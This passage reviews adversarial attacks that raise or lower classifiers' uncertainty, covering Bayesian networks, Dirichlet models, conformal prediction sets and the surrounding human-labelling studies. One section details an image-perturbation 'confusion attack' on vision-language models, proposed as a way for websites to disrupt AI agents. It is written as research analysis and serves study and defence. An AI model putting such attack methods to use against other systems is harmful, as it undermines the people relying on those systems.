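The sum is the average entropy of the individual networks, usually interpreted as aleatoric uncertainty. The remainder I is the mutual information between the prediction and the weights. It measures how much the networks disagree and is usually interpreted as epistemic uncertainty.

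If two networks both assign probability 0.5 to each of two classes, the entropy of their average prediction is 0.69 nats and the mutual information is zero. If one network instead gives the first class 0.99 and the other gives it 0.01, the average and its entropy are unchanged, but the mutual information is 0.64 nats.

An attacker who makes every network assign equal probability to all classes maximizes predictive entropy but also removes the disagreement between networks, which mutual information measures. A system that rejects inputs with high predictive entropy would reject such an image, while one that rejects inputs with high mutual information would accept it. To make the second system reject an image, the attacker has to make the networks confidently predict different classes.

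### Estimating the gradient by sampling

*Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* separates attacks on one summary of the prediction from attacks on the whole predictive distribution. Both kinds of attack work for classification and regression and need only samples from the model.

The attack on a summary, which the paper calls a point attack, moves an average $\mu(x')$ towards a target $G^*$ by minimising their squared distance. The average can be a predicted mean, an expected profit or, for a classifier, the vector of class probabilities $\bar p(x')$. To raise entropy, the attacker sets the target to the uniform distribution u. The gradient is

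$$\nabla J = 2\,\bigl(\bar p(x') - u\bigr)^{\top}\,\nabla \bar p(x')$$

Both factors are averages over the posterior, so the attacker estimates each from sampled networks. The two estimates need separate samples because using the same networks for both correlates their errors, which biases the product even though each estimate is unbiased.

The general method also samples labels. A sampled label can't change smoothly with the image, so the method uses the identity $\nabla \pi = \pi\,\nabla \log \pi$ to get a gradient. For a classifier, the attacker could skip both steps because each network outputs all K probabilities exactly.

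A distribution attack moves the whole prediction towards a chosen distribution $\pi_A$ by minimising $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_A\,\|\,\bar p(x'))$. With a uniform target this is the uniform cross-entropy loss, applied to the average output. For a label y drawn from the target and weights γ drawn from the posterior, the gradient is the average over y of

$$-\,\frac{\mathbb{E}_\gamma\bigl[\nabla\, p_y(x',\gamma)\bigr]}{\mathbb{E}_\gamma\bigl[p_y(x',\gamma)\bigr]}$$

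Replacing the top and bottom of this fraction with sample averages gives a biased answer, because the average of a ratio is generally not the ratio of the averages. The bias shrinks as the number of sampled networks grows, and the paper removes it with multilevel Monte Carlo. Level 0 estimates the ratio from a small number of networks, $M_0$, and each further level doubles that number. On average, the level-0 estimate plus all the corrections from one level to the next equals the exact gradient. At each step the attacker picks a level at random, usually a low one, computes its correction and divides that correction by the probability of picking that level. If level ℓ has a probability proportional to $2^{-1.5\ell}$, for example, each pick needs about 2.2 times $M_0$ networks on average.

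The bias may do little harm when the goal is to raise uncertainty. In the extreme case of one sampled network, the fraction becomes the gradient of $-\log p_y(x',\gamma)$, and following it on average flattens each network's prediction separately. This goal is stricter than flattening the average prediction, but meeting it also flattens the average. The exact gradient helps when the norm ball is too small to flatten each network's prediction but large enough to make the networks disagree.

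### Raising entropy on digits, lowering it on letters

The classification experiment uses a Bayesian network with two hidden layers of ten neurons each, trained on the handwritten digits of MNIST. Variational inference approximates the true posterior over the network's weights with a simpler distribution. The unfamiliar images come from notMNIST, which contains the letters A to J in the same format. Without an attack, the network gives low entropy on digits and high entropy on letters, so a system could use entropy to filter out the letters.

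The attacker can undermine this filter by raising entropy on digits or lowering it on letters. The perturbations stay in an $\ell_2$ ball, and the main results are for a radius of ε = 0.5. Spread evenly over 784 pixels with values from 0 to 1, this is about 4.6 of the 255 colour levels per pixel. At this radius, both types of attack raised the entropy on digits so much that entropy became nearly useless for recognising unfamiliar images. Lowering the entropy on letters was harder, and the effect grew more gradually with ε, but ε = 0.5 still removed most of the difference in entropy between letters and digits.

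*Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* also tested how the attack affects a system that filters images by entropy. Given an equal mixture of digits and letters, the system kept a chosen fraction with the lowest entropy and classified only those. Accuracy on the kept images was high before the attack and dropped sharply afterwards, whatever fraction the system kept.

Averaging probably explains part of the asymmetry. The average prediction has low entropy only if nearly all the sampled networks are confident in the same class, but it has high entropy if they are unsure or disagree. However, the experiment changes both the direction of the attack and the images, and letters may be harder to perturb than digits. Attacking the same images in both directions would separate the two explanations.

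The distribution attack raised entropy more than the point attack on digits, but the two did about equally well on letters. The loss gradients are a likely reason. When a ten-class output assigns 0.999 to one class, the squared distance to uniform has a gradient of only about 0.002 on the top logit, compared with 0.9 for uniform cross-entropy. These attacks don't take the gradient's sign, so the point attack can start very slowly on an image the network classifies with high confidence.

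The paper also applies the point attack to an ensemble by treating its members as samples from a posterior, which requires almost no change to the algorithm. Galil and El-Yaniv had already shown with ACE that averaging networks or dropout runs gives little protection against larger steps.

#### Why regression can be harder to attack

Attacks on uncertainty sometimes failed in linear regression, and the reason helps to explain why classifiers are exposed. In a Bayesian linear regression with known noise variance σ², the predictive variance at an input x is

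$$\sigma^2 + x^{\top}\Lambda^{-1}x$$

where the matrix Λ grows with the training data. The attacker can't change the noise term, and with plenty of data the other term is tiny. The experiment therefore used only ten data points, and the attacker tried to quadruple the variance at a point near them. A perturbation of length 1 still fell short, because the point had to move well away from the data. With 1,000 data points the attack could work again if the two input variables were strongly correlated (about 0.98), since such data say little about some directions.

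In a softmax classifier, the entropy of each individual network's prediction depends on the image rather than on a fixed noise term, so an attacker can raise it no matter how much training data was used.

The regression results also give some evidence on attackers with partial knowledge. In one case study, a small Bayesian network predicts wine quality from 11 measurements, and the attacker tries to change both the mean and the variance of the prediction. Attackers with the wrong network architecture, or with only a third of the training data, did nearly as well as a white-box attacker. Attackers who knew only the seven least informative measurements did much worse. In the linear example, though, an attacker with a different dataset and different prior assumptions found no successful attack on the variance at any budget. Attacks on a model's uncertainty may transfer less reliably than attacks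 on its mean prediction.

### An entropy attack on an adversarially trained network

*A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* includes an attack that uses PGD to maximise predictive entropy. The attack targets Bayesian convolutional networks trained on MNIST and has an $\ell_2$ budget of 2, four times the budget above. The table compares an undefended network with three trained on attacked images. Log loss is the ordinary classification loss averaged over the test images, and a uniform output gives a loss of 2.30.

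| Training | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy, entropy attack | Log loss, no attack | Log loss, entropy attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| Adversarial training | 0.87 | 0.79 | 2.82 | 3.24 |
| One-step attack plus random noise | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| Mixture of attacks and noise | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.22 | 0.43 |

The paper suggests that the attack exploits weaknesses in the adversarially trained network's calibration, but most of the gap between that network and the undefended one existed before the attack. The attack lowered the undefended network's accuracy by seven points and the adversarially trained network's by eight. Even on clean images, the adversarially trained network had a worse log loss than a uniform guess, which means it made some very confident mistakes.

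This network also doesn't represent adversarial training well. Ordinary PGD cut its accuracy to 14%, although the training is meant to resist such attacks. Adding random noise to the same kind of one-step training attack raised accuracy under PGD to 67%. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about whether adversarial training in general makes a model easier to confuse, and it doesn't seriously conflict with the partial protection that Hong and colleagues found against DeepSloth.

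Under the entropy attack, adversarial training reduced the typical prediction error on two of three regression datasets, from 15.6 to 6.7 on the wine data and from 8.1 to 6.3 on a building-energy dataset. It raised the error on the third, California house prices, from 0.45 to 1.97.

The attack also seems to have been fairly weak at raising uncertainty. The paper doesn't report entropies, but it gives the undefended network's average log loss as 0.41. A uniform output has a log loss of 2.30 and no output can have a negative loss, so at most 18% of the network's outputs were uniform. Ordinary PGD with the same budget reduced this network's accuracy to 6%, so the budget allowed large changes to the output. The search may have stalled on images the network classified with high confidence, where the gradient of entropy is small.

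The network trained on a mixture had the highest accuracy under the entropy attack. A fifth of its training examples came from a one-step version of an entropy attack, so it had been trained on inputs similar to those in the test.

### Dirichlet models

Some networks represent uncertainty about the output distribution without sampling. They output K positive numbers $\alpha_1, \dots, \alpha_K$, the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, which is a probability distribution over output distributions. The Dirichlet's mean gives class c the probability $\alpha_c/\alpha_0$, where $\alpha_0$ is the sum of the parameters. This sum, called the precision, works like a count of the evidence behind the prediction.

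A single pass through the network gives several measures of uncertainty. Differential entropy measures how widely the Dirichlet spreads over the possible output distributions. It can be negative and is highest when every output distribution is equally likely. Mutual information is calculated between the label and the output distribution drawn from the Dirichlet, rather than between the label and the weights as in a Bayesian neural network. The table compares the measures for three classes.

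| Parameters | Mean output | Predictive entropy | Precision | Differential entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100, 1, 1 | 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.11 | 102 | −7.25 | 0.008 |
| 100, 100, 100 | uniform | 1.10 | 300 | −4.52 | 0.003 |
| 1, 1, 1 | uniform | 1.10 | 3 | −0.69 | 0.265 |

An attack that moved the output from the first row to the second would maximise predictive entropy, but the model would look more certain than before if measured by precision or mutual information. The second row describes an ambiguous image of a familiar kind, and the third describes an unfamiliar kind of image. A system that rejects inputs with low precision would reject only the third.

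Some of the earliest attacks on uncertainty targeted these models. In *Evaluating Robustness of Predictive Uncertainty Estimation*, Kopetzki, Charpentier and colleagues (2020) used PGD to raise or lower the differential entropy, a year before ACE. They could compute its gradient directly because differential entropy has a closed form for these models. They trained four kinds of Dirichlet network on CIFAR-10 and used differential entropy to separate CIFAR-10 images from photographs of house numbers. The next table gives the area under the ROC curve. A value below 0.5 means that the CIFAR-10 images tended to receive higher uncertainty than the house numbers.

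| Model | No attack | Raise on CIFAR-10, ε = 0.2 | Raise on CIFAR-10, ε = 0.5 | Lower on house numbers, ε = 0.2 | Lower on house numbers, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PostNet | 0.87 | 0.56 | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.34 |
| PriorNet | 0.62 | 0.36 | 0.14 | 0.36 | 0.15 |
| DDNet | 0.87 | 0.64 | 0.29 | 0.66 | 0.26 |
| EvNet | 0.88 | 0.52 | 0.25 | 0.61 | 0.48 |

The budgets are $\ell_2$ lengths. A length of 0.5 spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image changes each value by only about 2.3 colour levels, yet it reversed the ranking for all four models in the raising attack. PriorNet's training included unfamiliar images, and DDNet was trained to imitate an ensemble, but neither training method prevented the reversal.

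EvNet was the only model whose uncertainty was clearly easier to raise than to lower. For the other three models, attacks in the two directions did similar damage, so the asymmetry in the Bayesian experiment on digits and letters doesn't hold in general. These results concern the ranking of images by differential entropy and don't show how close the mean outputs came to uniform.

### Enlarging conformal prediction sets

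Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a set of classes that contains the true one at a stated rate, such as 90%. A common version uses separate labelled calibration images to find the threshold τ that the true class's score reaches on about 90% of them. For a new image, the set contains every class that scores at least τ. The 90% guarantee holds on average if the calibration and test images are exchangeable, which roughly means that they come from the same source. A large set indicates high uncertainty.

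Flattening the output can enlarge the prediction set or empty it. With softmax scores and ten classes, a uniform output gives each class 0.10, so the set contains all ten classes if the threshold τ is below 0.10 and none if τ is above it. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) distinguishes attacks that make the sets miss the true label from attacks that preserve coverage but make the sets much larger.

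An attack of the second kind is OPSA, which Bao, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness with Conformal Prediction*, designed for an attacker who doesn't know τ. It uses the true class's score $f_y$ as a stand-in for the threshold and maximises a smooth count of the classes that score at least as high:

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} \sigma\!\left(\frac{f_k(x') - f_y(x')}{T}\right), \qquad \sigma(a) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a}}$$

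With ten classes, a uniform output scores 5 on this objective, but an output that puts the true class far below the nine others scores almost 9.5. OPSA therefore favors outputs that rank the true class last, which makes it partly a misclassification attack. It also requires the true label.

Bao and colleagues tested OPSA with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255 and a target coverage of 90%. The table gives the average number of classes in the set for models trained with TRADES, a form of adversarial training.

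| Dataset | No attack | PGD, ten steps | OPSA, ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1.51 | 3.96 | 4.02 |
| CIFAR-100 | 8.81 | 32.05 | 32.30 |
| mini-ImageNet | 10.91 | 43.19 | 44.12 |

Both attacks made the sets roughly three to four times as large, and OPSA's advantage over ordinary PGD was at most about 2%. Accuracy also fell, on CIFAR-10 from 78% to 52% under OPSA and to 51% under PGD. When the top class is wrong on about half the images, the sets must include more lower-ranked classes to contain the true class 90% of the time, so errors alone would make them grow.

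Coverage stayed near 90% because Bao and colleagues attacked both the calibration and test images, which kept the two sets exchangeable. Coverage would not be guaranteed if the calibration images were clean and the test images were attacked. The table shows how much larger the prediction sets become when coverage is maintained under a known attack, but it is less informative about a surprise attack.

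Researchers also disagree about the effect of adversarial training on set size. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* cites evidence that it enlarges the sets even for clean images, while *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* (2025) reports smaller sets. Bao and colleagues compared adversarially trained models only with each other, so their results don't show whether adversarial training enlarges or shrinks the sets.

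### Raising the token entropy of vision-language models

A vision-language model answers questions about an image by producing text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It picks each token from a probability distribution over its vocabulary, and an attacker can perturb the image to raise the entropy of that distribution. Hoscilowicz and Janicki (2025), in *Adversarial Confusion Attack*, did this for the first token of the answer to "Describe this image." They suggest that websites could use such images to keep AI agents from operating on their pages.

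The attack maximises the average entropy over several open models at once, counting only each model's 50 most likely tokens. Including the whole vocabulary made the optimisation unstable, and keeping only five tokens made the images transfer less well. The main experiment perturbed a screenshot of one web page for 50 steps against four models from the Qwen and LLaVA families. The measure of success is the entropy on the attacked image divided by the higher of the entropies on the clean image and on one with random noise.

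With an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.01, or about 2.6 colour levels, the best setting multiplied entropy by 2.3 on average, ranging from 1.3 for LLaVA-1.6 to 3.2 for Qwen3-VL. Entropy on the clean image was below 0.6 nats for every model, so even a 3.2-fold increase gives at most about 1.9 nats, far below the 3.9 nats of a uniform distribution over 50 tokens.

The attacks hardly transferred to other models. When Hoscilowicz and Janicki optimised the image on two models from one family and tested it on a model from the other, entropy rose by only about 10%. Commercial models, including GPT-5.1, still described the web page correctly.

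Larger effects required a budget of 1.0, which lets every pixel take any value. Entropy then rose fivefold on the attacked models and by 65% on held-out ones, and several commercial models described scenes that weren't there. An image changed this much may no longer show the original web page, so it isn't an uncertainty adversarial example.

The entropy of the first token is also a loose measure of uncertainty about an image, because it rises when a model splits its probability between "The" and "This", even if both lead to the same correct description. In the white-box tests, the largest rises in entropy usually came with repetitive, meaningless text, while confident descriptions of objects that didn't exist tended to come with smaller rises.

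## Whether people still see the original class

An attack that makes a classifier unsure about a picture of a frog exposes a fault only if the picture still clearly shows a frog. Calling the high entropy an error takes three premises:

1. The original image has one clear label.
2. A perturbation inside the norm ball leaves that label as clear as it was.
3. A classifier should be confident about an image with one clear label.

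Attack papers rarely test the premise that people still see the original class. If a perturbed image of a frog also leaves people unsure whether it shows a frog or a bird, a classifier that is unsure between the same two classes may be right. The premise matters less for misclassification attacks, because a confident answer of "truck" would be wrong whether people saw a frog or were unsure.

### Three readings of a fixed label

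Researchers can mean different things when they say that the true label has not changed.

Papers usually give the perturbed image the original's label without further checks. A reasonable defence is that a label describes the thing photographed. A scan of a patient with a tumour still comes from that patient after someone alters the pixels, even if doctors can no longer find the tumour in it. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, also refuse to define a mistake as a departure from human judgement, since no image could then fool a person. But they concede that it is hard to say what class a picture belongs to when it no longer shows a real scene, and they assume that their perturbations are too small to change the class.

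In a second sense, people still see the original class if most of those who look at the perturbed image give it the original label, which makes that label human-consistent. A majority vote is enough to judge a classifier's predicted label but is a poor way to judge its confidence, because an image passes whether 51% or 100% of viewers choose "frog".

The strictest reading requires the distribution of human answers to stay concentrated on the original class. This suits uncertainty attacks best because it compares people's answers with the classifier's output probabilities. If 98% of people choose "frog" before the attack and 97% after it, the picture doesn't justify a flat output, but if the share falls to 60%, some of the classifier's uncertainty is reasonable.

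Human judgment is not always the right standard for how confident a classifier should be. A classifier may detect real evidence in a scan that doctors cannot see, and it should then stay confident even when they are unsure. For photographs of everyday objects, a better standard is hard to find, because the labels usually came from human agreement.

### Human answers to clean images

For clean CIFAR-10 images, researchers already have the distribution of human answers. For *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (2019), Peterson, Battleday and colleagues recruited 2,571 people online to sort the 10,000 test images into the ten classes. Each person labelled 200 images with no time limit. The team excluded the 14 people who scored below 75% on a set of obvious images. The dataset, CIFAR-10H, contains 511,400 answers, about 51 per image.

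Some CIFAR-10 images lie close to the boundary between two classes, which is one reason Peterson and colleagues chose the dataset. For those images, the first premise fails before anyone perturbs them. An evaluation of an uncertainty attack could use CIFAR-10H to exclude them, or at least report them separately.

The same paper gives a mathematical reason to score a classifier against human answers. Let $h_c$ be the share of people who choose class c for an image, and $p_c$ the classifier's probability for it. If the human shares approximate how labels are really distributed for such an image, the classifier's expected loss is

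$$-\sum_{c} h_c \log p_c$$

This is lowest when p equals h. So if a tenth of viewers see a bird, the classifier should give "bird" a probability of 0.1. Ordinary training instead treats h as 1 for a single class and 0 for the rest. When Peterson and colleagues trained eight network designs on the human distributions, the networks became much less confident in their wrong answers and only slightly less confident in their right ones.

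People may split 90% to 10% on an image because each is slightly unsure, or because nine in ten are certain of one class and the rest are certain of another. CIFAR-10H records one choice per person, so it cannot distinguish these cases, just as an ensemble's average output does not show whether its members are unsure or disagree. It covers only clean images, so it tests the first premise but not the second.

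### Attacked images that people also get wrong

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) ran the most direct test of the second premise at the usual budget of 8/255 in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They wanted to know why CIFAR-10 classifiers remained so far from perfect under attack. Their best model set a record of 73.71% accuracy against AutoAttack, but projected accuracy levelled off near 90% even with unlimited computing power. One possible explanation was that some attacked images no longer showed the labelled object.

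AutoAttack had fooled the model on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three members of the research team labelled all 2,629 attacked images, choosing one of the ten classes and marking their confidence as low or high. GPT-4, a language model that accepts images, did the same. The three people then labelled the clean originals. They worked in batches of 100, at their convenience, over several days.

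Bartoldson and colleagues called an attacked image valid if at least two of the four labellers labelled it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. 1,902 images were valid and 727 were invalid. Among the invalid images, 39% were "deceptive", meaning that the model and a majority of the labellers chose the same wrong class. The others were "ambiguous" and showed no object clearly.

| Accuracy under attack | All 10,000 images | Without the 727 invalid images |
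|---|---|---|
| The model | 73.71% | 79.49% |
| Average person (estimate) | 90.46% | 96.46% |

The estimates of human accuracy assume that people would correctly label all 7,371 attacked images that the model got right, but nobody checked this. If people mislabeled one in twenty of those images, the first estimate would fall from 90.46% to 86.8%. On the images people labeled, their average accuracy was about 64%, compared with 44% for GPT-4.

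The abstract reports human performance near 90% and attributes the shortfall to invalid images, but the 727 invalid images are only 7.3% of the test set. The rest of the shortfall comes from mistakes on valid images, since the average person labelled only about 83% of those correctly. The selected images were also hard before the attack, as people mislabelled more than a tenth of the clean versions. Their accuracy was 25% lower on the attacked versions than on the clean ones, which puts their clean accuracy between 85% and 89%, depending on whether the 25% is a proportion or a difference in percentage points.

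The validity rule is lenient. A horse image passes if one person is sure it shows a horse, even if the other two see a dog. Any image that two of the three people labelled correctly also passes, so at least 727 images, and probably more, lacked a human majority for the original label. If all four labellers guessed at random with low confidence, about 5% of images would still count as valid.

Three colleagues are a small and unusual sample. They knew CIFAR-10 well, and the web page told them the images were perturbed. Three answers per image are also too few to estimate the distribution of labels people would give. If nine in ten people would call an image a frog, all three labellers would agree on "frog" 73% of the time, and the image would seem unambiguous.

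People assign a deceptive image to a new class, so a classifier would be wrong to give either the original label or a uniform output. High entropy may be the best available answer for an ambiguous image. About 440 images, or 4.4% of the test set, were ambiguous.

None of these rates applies to uncertainty attacks, because AutoAttack searches for wrong labels. An uncertainty attack that stops near the decision boundary may add fewer features of another class, which would make the image less confusing to people. But the image would also be between classes for the model, and people may find it hard to classify too. One example from Bartoldson and colleagues suggests that they do. They took a picture of a horse that AutoAttack had turned into something like a dog, and applied the weaker ten-step PGD attack they used in training. The result looked to people like a dog, a horse or a blend of the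 two.

#### Follow-ups

Bartoldson and colleagues put some of their images in an online quiz so that others could add to the estimates. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025), which concerns a defence that combines several resolutions of the same image, reports a less formal check. People at a lecture looked at images attacked at 8/255, picked from a short list of classes, and agreed with the attacker's target label. The note gives no counts, and a short list makes agreement easier, but the note concludes, as the earlier study did, that benchmarks should not assume that perturbations of this size never change the class people see.

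Larger human studies of adversarial images often test whether people notice the change rather than which class they see. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) describes a survey in which 330 people tried to spot perturbed bird photographs at budgets from 1/255 to 8/255. *SCOOTER* (2025) offers a statistically careful procedure for testing whether people notice the changes made by attacks with no norm limit. Noticing a change is a poor substitute for labelling the image, because someone may see odd grain all over a picture and still have no doubt that it shows a frog.

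### People with little time

Elsayed and colleagues tested whether perturbations that fool many networks also fool people who see an image only briefly. They attacked ten networks at once, each with an added layer that imitates the human retina's blurring. In the main conditions, each colour value could change by up to 32 of 255 levels, four times the usual limit. Thirty-eight people saw each image for about 63 to 71 milliseconds, followed by a burst of high-contrast patterns that cut off visual processing. They then chose between two classes, such as cat and dog.

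A perturbation might cause errors just by degrading the picture. To check this, the team also flipped each perturbation upside down before adding it to the same image. A flipped perturbation has almost the same statistics but no longer lines up with the picture, and it changed the networks' predictions on fewer than 1.5% of images. People made more mistakes with the unflipped perturbations. With cats and dogs, 22 of 35 participants were less accurate on images with unflipped perturbations than on those with flipped ones, and 29 were less accurate than on clean images.

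In another condition, neither available answer was correct. For example, participants might see an image of an aeroplane that the attack had pushed towards "dog", and have to choose between "cat" and "dog". They chose the attacker's class more often than chance. Loss of image quality alone would not explain this preference.

The experiment didn't ask participants how sure they were, so response times are its closest measure of uncertainty, though they are only indirect evidence. When the right answer was available, people took longer on attacked images than on clean or flipped ones in all three groups of classes, but only two of the comparisons were statistically significant. Elsayed and colleagues suggest that features of the true class and the attacker's class competed, which lowered people's confidence.

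These effects came from both the images and the short viewing times. Elsayed and colleagues chose perturbations they judged would not change the class for someone with unlimited time. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up by a team that included several of the same researchers, reported that people who could look at the cats and dogs for as long as they liked still made slightly more errors on attacked images than on controls, 13.5% against 8.9%.

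The follow-up also used smaller budgets, from 2 to 16 levels. People saw two perturbed copies of one picture, with no time limit, and chose the one that looked more like a given class. In one experiment, they might see two copies of an omelette and choose the one that looked more like a cat. At a budget of two levels, they picked the copy perturbed towards that class 52% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. A network not used to make the images picked it 85.3% of the time.

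This shows that people can respond to very small perturbations, but the second premise requires much less than total insensitivity to them. When Veerabadran and colleagues asked people directly what a single image showed, they made relatively few errors even at 16 levels. So people still seem to see the original class at twice the usual budget when the perturbations are made with ordinary networks. The photographs were 256 by 256 pixels, and the result may not hold for the much smaller images in CIFAR-10.

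### Perturbations made with robust networks

How much a perturbation affects people depends heavily on the network used to produce it. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, compared an ordinary ResNet50 with adversarially trained versions. They used each network to perturb photographs of animals, and had 119 people sort images into nine classes such as dog, frog and crab. Each image appeared for 200 milliseconds.

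The perturbations had an $\ell_2$ norm of up to 30, on images of 224 by 224 pixels with colour values from 0 to 1. For comparison, two unrelated ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart. Random noise with a norm of 30 has little effect on what people see, and perturbations from the ordinary network also had little effect. With perturbations from a robust network, about 90% of human answers no longer matched the original class.

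Attacks made with the robust networks could also steer people toward a particular class, which they then chose about 60% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. Varying the viewing time between 100 and 800 milliseconds made little difference to how often people abandoned the original class. This differs from the result on time-limited viewers, although even 800 milliseconds is much less than someone would need to study an ambiguous picture.

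A budget of 30 is large by the standards of most attacks. It is about two and a half times the length of a perturbation that changes every colour value of such an image by 8/255, which is 12.2. But with the most effective network, the probability that people chose the attacker's class passed 10% at a budget of about 9. An $\ell_2$ attack can concentrate its changes in a few places, so a perturbation of length 9 can still change some colour values by more than 8/255. Gaziv and colleagues found that perturbations made with networks trained for the $\ell_\infty$ norm were much less effective at steering people's choices.

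One of their experiments comes close to an uncertainty attack. They aimed at two classes at once, such as frog and bird, with a target probability of one half for each. People didn't choose each class half the time, as they would have if the attack had fully succeeded, but the pictures often combined recognisable features of both animals. Aiming at three classes was much harder with the same budget, so making people unsure among all ten CIFAR-10 classes would presumably be harder still.

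The experiment also used a different loss from an uncertainty attack. Its loss matched the probabilities of the two target classes and raised their logits, in order to produce strong evidence for both. An uncertainty attack can increase entropy by removing evidence for every class. The resulting images might look bland to people, or they might look like the original.

These findings support the second premise for attacks on ordinary networks and weaken it for attacks on robust ones. They also help explain the high rate of invalid images in Bartoldson and colleagues' study, which attacked the most robust classifier available. This makes defences harder to evaluate, because the better a defence works, the more likely a successful attack is to have changed what people see.

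### Images designed to be ambiguous

In *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs for Uncovering and Manipulating Human Perceptual Variability* (2025), Wei, Zhang and colleagues generated handwritten digits on a network's decision boundary and asked people about them. One method pulled a classifier's output towards an even split between two digits, such as 3 and 7. The other led two classifiers to give different answers with high confidence. A diffusion model, which generates images by gradually removing noise, kept the results looking like handwriting. When images were made without it, people often could not recognise them and answered almost at random.

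After removing careless participants, the team had 116,715 answers from 246 people for 19,943 images. The entropy of people's answers was near zero for about half the images and clearly higher for the rest. People also took longer over the images they disagreed about, with a correlation of 0.55 between entropy and response time.

Half the images therefore left the classifiers unsure or in conflict but seemed clear to people. That proportion is rough, because each image received only about six answers. If nine in ten people would read a digit as a 3, six viewers would all say "3" 53% of the time, and the measured entropy would then be zero.

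The entropy of one classifier had almost no relation to human entropy (rank correlation 0.08), but further training on the human answers raised the correlation to 0.74. A network's ordinary uncertainty is therefore a poor guide to which of these images people find ambiguous, though training on human answers can improve it substantially.

*Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs for Uncovering Human Perceptual Variability* (2025) applies a similar method to faces with uncertain expressions. For the study, 66 people gave 22,450 answers about 1,678 images.

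Both studies generated new images, so there was no original label to preserve and no norm ball to stay inside. There seems to be no published study in which people labelled images perturbed within a norm ball to raise a classifier's entropy, so the second premise is untested for the attacks that depend on it most.

*A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (Borji, 2026) provides some small, related evidence. Its attack reverses the usual constraint by moving a CIFAR-10 image at least a set distance from the original while the classifier keeps its correct label. Five people labelled the resulting images and could answer "cannot tell". They were right 85% of the time on clean images. When the change had an $\ell_2$ length of 1 or 2.5, they were right 88% of the time and almost never chose "cannot tell". For comparison, changing every pixel value by 8/255 gives a length of 1.74. At a length of 16,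 they were right 8% of the time and chose "cannot tell" on 83% of trials.

Each small perturbation received only 16 or 17 answers, and this attack was not designed to make the classifier unsure. The results still show that changes of this size do not always confuse people, and that people will use a "cannot tell" option when they need it.

### Scoring a uniform output against human answers

Suppose an attack succeeds completely and makes a ten-class classifier's output uniform. The loss against the copied label is always 2.30 nats, because the classifier gives the true class a probability of 0.1. A score based on human answers depends on what people see. The natural measure is the KL divergence KL(h‖p), where h is the distribution of human answers and p is the classifier's output. It equals the expected loss that Peterson and colleagues derive minus the entropy of the human answers, so a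 classifier that matches people exactly scores zero, however unsure they are. For a uniform output, the divergence is log 10 − H(h), the amount by which the entropy of the human answers falls short of its maximum.

The table compares the uniform output with two others. The confident output gives a probability of 0.91 to the original class and 0.01 to each of the other nine. The two-way output gives 0.46 to the original class, 0.46 to one rival and 0.01 to each of the other eight. All scores are in nats, and lower is better.

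| Human answers to the perturbed image | Uniform output | Confident output | Two-way output |
|---|---|---|---|
| All choose the original class | 2.30 | 0.09 | 0.78 |
| 90% original, 10% the rival | 1.98 | 0.22 | 0.45 |
| 50% original, 50% the rival | 1.61 | 1.66 | 0.08 |
| Spread evenly over all ten | 0 | 1.85 | 1.54 |

If people split 90 to 10 between two classes, the uniform output is still badly wrong. If they split evenly between two classes, the uniform output and the confident one are about equally bad, since the uniform output gives probability to the eight classes that people have ruled out and the confident one doesn't reflect their doubt. The uniform output has zero error only when people's answers are spread evenly over all ten classes.

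A majority vote would hide most of these differences, because it gives the same result for the first two rows and no clear result for the last two.

The order of the two distributions matters here, as it did for the attack losses. With the output first, KL(p‖h) would be infinite for a uniform output whenever viewers left one class unchosen, even if their answers covered the other nine evenly. Putting the human answers first makes the score infinite only if the classifier gives zero probability to a class that somebody chose. This score evaluates only the output distribution, so a system's decision to reject an uncertain image needs a separate penalty.

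### A protocol for the missing experiment

Testing the second premise requires images from an actual uncertainty attack. One workable design starts with 1,000 CIFAR-10 images on which the CIFAR-10H annotators nearly all agree, so that the first premise holds. Each image appears in four versions: clean, with random noise, with an entropy-raising perturbation made against an ordinary classifier, and with one made against an adversarially trained classifier. All perturbations have a budget of 8/255, and the noise matches the attacks in $\ell_2$ length, as in Borji's study. If people do worse on the attacked images than on the noisy ones, the direction of the perturbation matters as well as its size.

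The labellers should have no stake in the result and should not know which version they are seeing. Fifty answers per version would roughly match CIFAR-10H, but even if all fifty people agreed, the true rate of disagreement could be as high as 6%. The whole design needs 200,000 answers, or 1,000 people labelling 200 images each. At CIFAR-10H's 15 minutes per person and the $8 to $15 an hour that Veerabadran and colleagues paid, that would cost about $2,000 to $3,750. Medical images would need specialist labellers, who would cost much more.

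Participants in the main experiment should have unlimited viewing time, because the experiment tests what the image shows rather than what people notice quickly. A separate group could see each image for 200 milliseconds. If only that group became unsure, the original label would still be correct, but an attack might matter where people have to check images quickly.

No participant should see both the clean and perturbed versions of a photograph, since the clean one would reveal the original class. Clean images should still appear throughout, to check who is paying attention and to measure the baseline level of disagreement in this task. The existing CIFAR-10H answers can't provide that baseline because the labellers had no way to say they were unsure.

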